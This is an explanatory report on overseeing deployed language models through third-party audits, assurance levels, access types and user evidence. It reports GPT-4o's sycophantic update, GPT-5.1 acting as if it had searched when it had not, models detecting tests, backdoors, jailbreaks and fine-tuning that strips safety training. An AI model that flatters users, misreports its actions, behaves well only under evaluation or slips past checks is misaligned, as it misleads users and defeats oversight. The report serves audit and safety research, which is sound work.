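# Outside oversight of language models after release: third-party audits, detection of AI-written text, and review by users

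## What stays unknown about a language model when it is released

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to write a reply to whatever a person types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts.

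Companies test a model before they release it and monitor it to some extent afterwards. Auditors, regulators, researchers, teachers, doctors, journalists and users also check it. They can examine the system, try to trace a piece of text back to it, or collect and judge accounts of what happened to people who used it. These outside checks are useful because much about a model is still unknown when it is released, and some of it can't be discovered until people use it.

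### How a model reaches the public

The company that develops a model, or runs it as a service, is the provider. Deployment means making the model available for real use. OpenAI does this through an app, ChatGPT, and by selling access to an API, which lets another organisation's software send text to the model and get text back. An organisation that uses a provider's model in its own product or work is a deployer. The language-learning company Duolingo became a deployer when it built GPT-4 into Duolingo Max. Other providers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have published the weights of their models, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers.

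Few people use a language model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Testing the model may give different results from testing the system.

How a model reaches the public also determines who can see what goes wrong (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*). OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, so one company holds the records. With an API, the records are split between companies. The deployer receives its users' data, and the host processes the same traffic, though its customers expect it not to inspect that traffic. Mistral Large involves another company because Microsoft hosts Mistral's model on its own servers. When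 someone runs downloaded weights on a private machine, no company receives any record, and the provider cannot withdraw that copy if a serious fault is found later.

### What can change after release

A model's name does not reliably identify the version that is running. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. An update in late April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

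OpenAI's tests of the new version of GPT-4o had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see the problem. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a provider or deployer places ahead of a conversation, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Between that Thursday and the following Tuesday, a person chatting with "GPT-4o" could have used the old model, the new one, the new one under different instructions, and then an earlier one again. An auditor who tested GPT-4o on the Wednesday before the rollout would have had accurate results about a model that ChatGPT's users no longer had by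 the weekend.

Filters and tools can change as well. A filter blocks some inputs or outputs, and whoever runs the system can tighten or loosen it. A tool, such as a web browser, lets the model do new things and go wrong in new ways. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe how GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They tried to forecast how often a later model, GPT-5.4, would do this by taking real conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in live use was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the test set-up and the live service.

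The way people use a model also changes after release. OpenAI wrote in its account of the sycophancy episode that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting system prompts over the same months, so the researchers could not say how much of this variation came from the users.

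### Why tests before release leave gaps

Users ask a model questions that its testers did not, and Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evaluation gap". In one case they mention, researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested six models on clinical questions in English and in Hausa, a major West African language. All six answered competently in English. In Hausa, a leading model still followed the medical guidelines, but the class of smaller models that a poorly resourced clinic could run did not. The study was small, with 128 responses on three conditions, but it is enough to show that a provider can release a model as safe on tests that never covered the language, or the compressed version, that people will use.

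A language model can also recognise when a transcript comes from a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of standard test, and only 5.38% of real conversations. Much of this came from obvious clues such as exam-style wording, and recognising a test does not mean a model will behave differently in it. Still, a model that can tell them apart so easily could behave well only when tested, and the test score alone would not show this.

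Testing a model on its own does not show how well people will do when they use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to work through at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to three models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They also did worse than a control group who used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Transcripts partly explain why. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.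 Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but only another trial with real people would show whether they are.

Some harm builds up slowly over a conversation. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice medical questions into conversations by offering the options one at a time, much as a worried patient might suggest one theory after another. On difficult published cases, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points compared with seeing all the options at once. When the researchers removed the correct answer, so that the safe response was "none of the above", the model's success rate fell by 29.5 points because it accepted wrong suggestions. The test only loosely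 resembles a real consultation, but most of the 17 models did worse in the same way.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language in real conversations could grow over repeated exchanges even when each reply looked harmless by itself. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations from one week of traffic on Anthropic's Claude. They found a severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of them. Most of the patterns they identified in this category grew worse as the conversation went on. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion, which may help to explain why OpenAI's trial users had liked the sycophantic GPT-4o.

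At 100 million conversations a day, the volume that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, a rate of 0.076% comes to 76,000 conversations daily. At that volume, a failure too rare to show up reliably in testing can still happen every day after release. For example, if a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, even a large trial of one million has roughly a 10% chance of containing at least one instance. After release, the failure would occur about ten times a day.

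Some effects of a language model can't be seen in any single conversation. In a field experiment, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients who received a chatbot's advice before seeing a doctor were less likely to leave with a prescription. The share of visits that ended in one was 4.5 percentage points lower, against a baseline of 88.8%. No individual patient or doctor could notice this difference. It may be good or bad (the same patients were slightly less likely to come back within two weeks), but a health service would want to know about a change of that size in how a country prescribes.

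### The case for watching models in use

Researchers argued early on that someone should systematically collect knowledge about models after their release. *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Ezell and Loeb, 2023) notes that the United States divides oversight of AI by sector, while a general-purpose model can cause harm in many sectors at once. The paper calls for a regulator that can monitor and investigate such harms in any sector and hold the developer responsible for its part in them.

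Stein and colleagues asked what such a regulator would need to know and grouped the answer by subject. Integration information covers which organisations and industries have built a model into their products, usage information covers what people do with those products, and impact and incident information covers what happened as a result. They argue mainly for combining these kinds of information. Suppose a handful of models screen job applications for hundreds of employers. Each employer sees only its own applications, so only someone who knew both which models the employers used and whom they turned down could detect a bias that shut the same applicants out everywhere.

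Precedents for monitoring AI after release come from other industries, and their results are mixed. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks a drug's effects across the population and can add a warning or take the drug off the market. Investigation boards have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in hospitals works best when a standard corrective action follows the report. These precedents make it plausible that monitoring would work for AI, but they don't show that it does.

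Collecting and sharing this information has drawbacks. Stein and Dunlop (2024) concede in *Safe beyond sale*, a shorter statement of the same case, that governments reading people's chats would limit political freedom. Usage data can also expose a company's business to its rivals, and detailed incident reports can teach attackers.

Better tests may shrink the problem. The forecasting method that missed so badly on the browser habit did well elsewhere. In the categories where Williams and colleagues could compare methods, and where the rate of a misbehaviour changed appreciably between models, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, built from difficult prompts, did so 54% of the time. But the method needs records of how people used the previous model, and the provider holds the best of those records.

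### Three kinds of claim

Outsiders who check on a deployed model make claims about how the system behaves under examination, where the words in a text came from, or what happened to a person. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical case report, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, and for three months had replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, while the normal range goes up to 7.3. He developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital.

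This is solid evidence of what happened to him, since the laboratory values, the timeline and his recovery all fit. It doesn't show how many other people asked something similar and came to no harm. What ChatGPT wrote is also unknown, because the doctors never had the conversation log. They could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they suspected that what he read concerned another use of bromide, such as cleaning.

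A third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a system against a standard, could test the chatbot but could not recover what the man read on his screen. The doctors ran a small test of this kind themselves by asking ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. One question can show that a failure is possible, but estimating how common it is takes many more. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians put 222 patients' questions to four chatbots and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Those rates hold only for the versions and wording tested. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), researchers gave 41 models the same mental-health cases as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient, and the recommendations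 differed with who seemed to be asking.

If he had kept a printout, a reliable test of its origin could have shown whether the text came from ChatGPT rather than a website or another chatbot. A positive result would have given the doctors the link they lacked, but it would not have established that the advice was wrong in its context or that he had followed it.

Responsibility is a separate question. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that when a reporter asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

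### How a check can be wrong

Any of these checks can make two kinds of error, which are described with terms from medical testing. In an example with invented counts, a program screens 1,000 chatbot answers for unsafe medical advice, and doctors then read every answer to establish which ones contain it.

| | Program flags it | Program passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
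| Safe answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The 95 safe answers that the program flagged are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of all safe answers, which is 95 out of 950, or 10%. The 5 unsafe answers that the program missed are false negatives, and they make up 10% of the 50 unsafe answers. The base rate is the share of all answers that are unsafe, which is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

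Most of a program's flags can be wrong even if it misjudges only 10% of safe answers and 10% of unsafe ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, the program correctly flags 45 of them but also flags 95 of the 950 safe answers. If 130 were unsafe, more than half of the flags would be right. The same effect occurs in programs that detect AI-written text, where a false positive may be an essay that a student wrote without AI. User reports have a more basic problem. People report the conversations that went wrong, and usually nobody outside the company knows how many conversations there were in total.

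## What a third-party audit is and how much assurance it gives

A third-party audit of an AI company works much like a financial audit, in which an outsider examines a company's private records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail how this could work for the companies that develop the most capable models. It defines an audit as checking whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks must draw on non-public information, so a researcher who studies a chatbot only through its ordinary app is not auditing it in this sense.

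The definition applies to companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and mainly to those that keep their weights private. The auditor examines the whole company because testing a chatbot can't reveal some risks, such as poorly secured weights or a powerful model that only staff use. The harms considered range from cyberattacks and stolen data to emotional dependence on a chatbot.

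### Checks that resemble an audit

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that produces a score. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas. The score alone doesn't show whether the company's claims about itself are true. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, came closer to an audit when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To extend its risk analysis to future models, though, METR trusted OpenAI's private statements about the company's plans.

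Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. It can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't establish whether the company deals with failures properly. The outside review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published, is a borderline case of an audit. OpenAI had studied how dangerous someone could make the model by training it further. Outside reviewers read unpublished drafts of this work and sent the company criticisms and recommendations. They examined its methods, as an auditor would, but mainly gave it advice.

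Government tests can also come close to being third-party audits. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, with deeper access than most outsiders get, and found problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues would allow a government body to act as an auditor, but these tests don't fully meet their definition of an audit because they covered particular systems and left most of the companies' practices unexamined.

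Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) write in *Auditing Large Language Models* that "auditing does not equal certification". A certificate needs a fixed standard and an institution that protects the process, while an audit can end with a list of problems and no verdict. The four-point rating in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) falls between the two. Each stage of a system's development gets a grade, and the lowest becomes the overall grade. A 2 means that the system falls below the industry's minimum expectations, but a 1 means only that the evaluators had too little information to judge.

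A company's own review is not a third-party audit, even if the reviewers are somewhat independent of the teams that build the product. Brundage and colleagues exclude internal audit departments for this reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried testing each other's systems, which avoids self-review but means a competitor examines each company's systems.

METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 has a better claim to be called a third-party audit. METR examined Anthropic's reasoning, test results, information about how the models were being used, and descriptions of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. That label is a little generous, since they also write that auditing as they define it does not yet exist. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR.

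### How an audit proceeds

Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot directs users who talk about suicide to crisis services, and that staff test this before every update. Under the process Brundage and colleagues propose, an auditor would first agree on the scope in a contract. If the contract covers only the English-language app, the audit will not show whether the claim holds in Spanish or through the API. The auditor therefore needs the right to widen the scope when something unexpected turns up.

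Next, before seeing any results, the auditor sets the criteria, which define what counts as a satisfactory answer and how many the chatbot must give. An auditor who had already seen the results would be tempted to adjust the pass mark. Criteria can come from laws, international standards, industry practice or the company's own promises, but there is not yet a detailed set for frontier AI that everyone accepts.

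The auditor then needs at least API access to the model, without tight limits on the number of requests. For this claim the auditor would also want the test records, a version of the chatbot without its safety filters, and interviews with the people who approve updates. The company should not watch the auditor's tests or keep the questions, because it could train the model to pass them. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

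The auditor gathers evidence by running test conversations and comparing the company's test records with the dates of, say, its last six updates. The auditor keeps enough notes for another auditor to repeat the work. If the chatbot mentioned crisis services in 97% of the test conversations, but two of the six updates went out untested, the findings would support the claim about the chatbot's behaviour and contradict the claim about testing.

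The company sees a draft of the report and can correct facts or add context, for example by showing that one of the untested updates changed only the colour of a button. The auditor still decides the conclusion, and the final report includes the company's objections and the auditor's answers. An arbitrator can settle any remaining dispute. The company may also fix problems before publication, so a favourable report sometimes describes a system that failed when the auditor first tested it.

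The board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator receive the full report. The public gets a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair. The summary should state the scope, the conclusions and the level of assurance. The report should list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, so that everyone knows which changes call for a new examination.

Few assessments work like this today. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Evaluators with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the company could influence the timing and scope of their work and what they published.

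### The four assurance levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different grounds. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The levels apply to the audit rather than the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The levels differ partly in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model reached an output, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it assigned to different words. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while it runs.

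| Level | Time and access | What a reader may conclude | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, some internal documents, key staff | The auditor found no glaring problem in the system examined | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; gray-box access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The company ran the tests it described and followed its procedure in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; secret systems; sophisticated fraud |
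| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to look at anything | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

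The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. For example, a company might claim that its staff test the chatbot before every update. At AAL-1 the auditor would largely accept the company's written statement. At AAL-2 the auditor would check the records for a sample of updates and rerun some of the tests, but would assume that the sample was typical and the records weren't forged. At AAL-3 the auditor would watch staff make the decisions. At AAL-4 the records would be kept in a system built to expose any alteration, and other teams would be trying to defeat that system.

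Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it gives better evidence than a company's account of itself. They admit that some other professions would not call such a limited review an audit. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. At that level the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, looks beyond a single system, and checks that the model it examines is the one in use. Mistakes about the most capable systems could do more harm, which justifies a more thorough audit. In January 2026, when the paper appeared, they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4, the highest level, infeasible.

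They estimate that an audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels, but they stress that these are loose guesses. They also want auditing to spread. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the organisation behind the proposal as an action-oriented think tank that promotes auditing and plans some pilot audits.

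Since then, Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Placing auditors inside a company is one of the methods that Brundage and colleagues suggest for reaching AAL-3 and above. But a level also depends on how long the auditors stay, what they may examine and how much they verify themselves, so neither announcement gives enough information to assign one.

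### Auditing the provider, the model and the application

Mökander and colleagues had earlier divided audits into three types by what the auditor examines. A governance audit examines who is responsible for what at the provider, how the provider manages risks, and what records it keeps of a model's development. A model audit tests the model before release, checking such things as how truthful it is, how well it resists attack, and how easily someone can extract personal data from it. An application audit examines a product that uses the model and continues after the product launches.

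A model can pass its audit while a product built on it fails. For example, a city council might set up a chatbot to tell tenants whether they qualify for help with their rent, using a model that did well on TruthfulQA and withstood the auditors' attacks. If the council's software supplies the model with last year's rules and instructs it to answer yes or no, the chatbot will turn away people who have since become eligible. The model audit is still accurate, because the error comes from the council's documents. Mökander and colleagues also point out that a strong TruthfulQA score does not mean that a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

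An application audit could catch the problem in two ways. The auditor would first ask whether the chatbot's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the provider intended. If the provider had warned against deciding eligibility without a human check, the chatbot would fail at this point. The auditor would then study the chatbot's effects, for instance by comparing its answers with correct decisions for a sample of tenants.

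The three audits are supposed to inform one another. The council's auditor should know the limits that the model audit found. Records of the chatbot's mistakes should go back to the provider, and the governance auditor should check that the provider acts on them.

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge the whole from a part in this way. The error can also make a system look worse than it is, since strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe. Yet the audits they propose would not cover the council, only companies that develop frontier models. They reason that an improvement at the developer benefits every product built on its model, and that an audit of the product is not fully credible unless someone has audited the model too. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory but use application audits more selectively,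 so under either proposal the tenants might be using a chatbot that nobody had audited.

### Following the rules and being safe

An audit report can be accurate and still give the public little information about safety. Suppose a company's policy is to run 100 test conversations about suicide before each update and release the update if at least 80 go well. An auditor confirms that staff ran the test every time and that the lowest score was 83. The company complied with its policy but released a chatbot that mishandled 17 of 100 test conversations about suicide.

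An audit report that only confirms that a company followed its own safety policy does half of what Brundage and colleagues require. They also want auditors to compare the company with applicable regulations and industry best practice. The regulations might not help much because, as Brundage and colleagues note, existing rules generally require a company to have a safety policy without demanding much of its content. The auditor would then have to rely on best practice and their own judgement. If the policy tolerates one failure in five, a useful report would state both that the company followed the policy and that the policy allows this failure rate.

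Mökander and colleagues distinguish a compliance audit, which compares conduct with a set standard, from a risk audit, which is a more open-ended study of how a system works and what could go wrong. They argue that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance about language models, because standards are immature and one model has many uses. A risk auditor would read the 17 failed conversations and test the model in long conversations and other languages, even if the policy mentioned neither.

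A failed compliance audit can also be misleading. A company that promises 99 good conversations out of 100 and achieves 97 has broken its policy, but its chatbot does better than the one that passed with 83. If customers and regulators look only at compliance, companies have a reason to promise little. Brundage and colleagues already find that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify.

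Checking compliance is still worthwhile because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether a company follows its policy, even if the policy is strict. It also lets critics of a weak policy concentrate on the policy itself.

### How long a finding lasts

An audit finding about a company's past conduct, such as that it tested all its updates last spring, stays true, but a finding about how its chatbot behaves, such as that it responds well to people in distress, may be out of date within a week if the provider updates the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or changes the software around it.

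Audits also take time to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026) covered February and March 2026 and came out on 19 May, when its most recent evidence was about seven weeks old. That delay can matter a lot for findings about how a model behaves, though it matters little for findings about how a company makes decisions.

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and again after a major release or serious incident, while software monitors the API's behaviour continuously. Each conclusion would apply to a specified model version, set of safety settings and form of access, and would lapse or be reviewed if any of these changed materially.

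Nobody has settled how large a change must be to count as material. If every small adjustment cancelled a finding, auditors could never keep up with companies that update their products constantly, but a high threshold would let a series of small changes add up to a different product. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, also reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A finding can lapse on time only if the auditor learns of the change, and Brundage and colleagues report that providers with overloaded servers have switched evaluators to weaker models without telling them.

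## What auditors can infer from tests, model access and data

If an auditor runs 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot and finds no failures, the chatbot could still fail 100,000 times a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations a day. The same reasoning applies to any audit that samples a model's behaviour.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Let p be the true failure rate, the share of conversations in which the chatbot does what the auditor is looking for. Each test comes out clean with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, so that one result doesn't help predict another, all n tests come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

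When a model passes all n tests, an auditor can estimate the highest failure rate, p, that is still plausible. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a chance below 5% is considered too unlikely, so the auditor solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, an auditor who sees no failures in n tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n tests.

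For 3,000 clean tests the ceiling is 1 failure in 1,000, or 100,000 failures a day. The true number could also be zero, and the auditor can't tell from these tests which is right. Lowering the ceiling to ten failures a day would take 30 million clean tests. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the ceiling to about 1 in 630, but the auditor would then know that the failure exists and could study how it happened.

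The calculation also assumes that someone marks the tests correctly. If the program that marks them misses half of all failures, the ceiling doubles to 6/n. The calculation further assumes that the tests are independent. An auditor who writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times has 3,000 tests, but a chatbot that handles one wording will often handle the others. In the worst case, the 3,000 tests are only as informative as 30, and the ceiling is 10%.

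The most important assumption behind the rule of three is that each test is a random draw from the conversations people have. If one conversation in 100 is a long exchange with someone in distress, and the chatbot mishandles one in ten of these but no other conversations, its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. An auditor who sends only short opening messages could run a million tests without a failure and report a ceiling of 3 in a million, which is more than 300 times too low. That ceiling would be correct for short opening messages, but more tests of the same kind would not reveal the failures in long exchanges.

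Deliberately difficult prompts cause the opposite error, because a chatbot that fails 5% of trick questions may fail far less often in ordinary use. Auditors can reduce this error by drawing tests from real conversations, as OpenAI did in its forecasting study, but those without the provider's records have to guess what people ask.

An average failure rate is the wrong thing to measure for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants dangerous instructions will keep rewording the request until it works and can then post the successful wording online. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that a test that finds no failures is also weak evidence if the model behaves well only because it detects the test.

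### What each kind of access gives an auditor

Auditors can do more than send messages to a model if the provider lets them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to the black-, gray- and white-box access described earlier. It covers information about how a company built, tested and deployed the system.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
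|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run test sets; attack the system by hand or by automated trial and error |
| Gray-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Use the probabilities as a clue to which wordings come closest to causing a failure |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Calculate attacks; look for concepts in the activations; bring out suppressed abilities |
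| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, deployment details, the company's own test results | Check how the company made its decisions; aim tests at likely weak points |

In the earlier example, a provider claims that its chatbot directs suicidal users to crisis services. An auditor with black-box access can see only whether the reply includes the crisis line. Word probabilities might show that the reply nearly began in a way that would have left it out. With the activations, the auditor could test whether the model had detected that the user was in danger, which helps distinguish a failure to detect the danger from a bad answer given despite detecting it. Logs would show how often users raise the subject and in what words. Documents would show the company's instructions to the model, and staff could explain why they chose them.

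Papers define these labels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, counts further training of the model as gray-box access and includes training data and internal documents in white-box access. Casper and colleagues count further training as white-box access and put documents in a separate category. An audit report that describes its access only as "white-box" therefore leaves unclear, for example, whether the auditors saw internal documents. Casper and colleagues are right that readers can't interpret an audit's results without knowing exactly what the auditors could see and do.

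*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outsiders and users often see behaviour in real use that may never appear in controlled tests. The people with the deepest access therefore do not necessarily have the best view of what goes wrong.

### The argument that black-box access is not enough

Casper and colleagues begin with an argument that is hard to dispute. Nobody can try every possible input, so auditors test the ones they expect to matter and miss failures that nobody thought of. An extreme case is a backdoor, which someone plants in a model to make it behave differently when a particular trigger appears. Without further assumptions, they write, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. The rule of three is consistent with this, because it assumes that tests are random draws from real use, and even then it only puts an upper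 limit on how often a failure happens.

Their next premise is that black-box results can mislead even when the auditor has asked about the right subject. The auditor's wording affects the result, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning is biased. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) gives some support for this. It manipulated models' internal computations and often found substantial bias, including where ordinary input-output tests showed little. A different black-box test then confirmed that the bias was a real risk. A better set of questions could therefore have exposed the problem without internal access, but the internal findings gave the auditors a reason to keep looking.

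Casper and colleagues also argue that finding a failure does not explain it. An auditor can't tell from outside whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't answer the question, because the reasons language models give tend not to match how they reached the answer. A developer who has only a list of bad replies may train the model to avoid only those replies.

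White-box methods are supposed to do better at all of this, but the evidence is more mixed. The best-known method uses gradients, which show how slightly adjusting each number in the calculation would change the output. An attacker with gradients can calculate which changes to an input make a failure more likely, instead of guessing. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient-based algorithm on a model with public weights and then trying the resulting text on the closed models. These attacks often look like gibberish, so a person writing test questions would be unlikely to think of them.

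Much of the evidence that gradients are useful comes from image recognition, where a program can adjust each pixel by a tiny amount. Text consists of separate words, which can't be adjusted this finely. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this makes gradients harder to use, and that people, or programs guided by people, write some of the most effective attacks on language models.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples, is a stronger reason to give auditors white-box access. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge often remains. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid most of this safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can find out what it would do if someone else fine-tuned it this way. This matters most for models whose weights can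 be downloaded or might be stolen.

Their example of what activations could show is about sycophancy. An auditor might suspect that a model changes its answers depending on whether the user is conservative or liberal. Sample conversations can reveal this behavior but can never rule it out. If no classifier could identify the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be much better evidence that the model was not adapting to them. In practice, though, an auditor can only show that the classifiers they tried have failed, and another one might succeed.

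Outside-the-box access lets auditors examine a model's training data and the company's own test results. Researchers found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training datasets by looking at the data. An auditor who learns that a company trained its model on the judgements of an unrepresentative group of people knows which biases to test for. With the company's test results, the auditor can concentrate on what the company didn't test.

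Casper and colleagues conclude that a rigorous audit needs both white-box access and thorough outside-the-box access, though these are not sufficient. They also warn that a shallow audit can be worse than none if it leads the public or a regulator to trust a system without good grounds.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the necessary minimum. Querying tests the actual system rather than a description of it, works regardless of the system's internals, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They also say the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the provider gives auditors the same system as everyone else and the model responds to auditors as it does to other users. The two papers are otherwise compatible, since neither proposes doing without queries and Cen and Alur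 leave open when an auditor needs more access.

### Secrecy, privacy and theft

Companies have reasons to refuse deeper access. A competitor could use details of a model's design and training to build a similar one, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and its weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

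Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study a model without taking a copy away. The auditor could use a mock model to develop a program that analyses activations, then send the program to the company, which would run it on its own servers and return the results. Alternatively, the auditor could work in a secure room at the company, much as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would set penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues also observe that AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers, so a company may lose more know-how through its own staff than through auditors.

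The technical details of giving auditors access to a model's weights and activations are not fully worked out. Letting an auditor see a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. To decide which requests are safe, Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which the company can object to a request and a third party rules on the objection.

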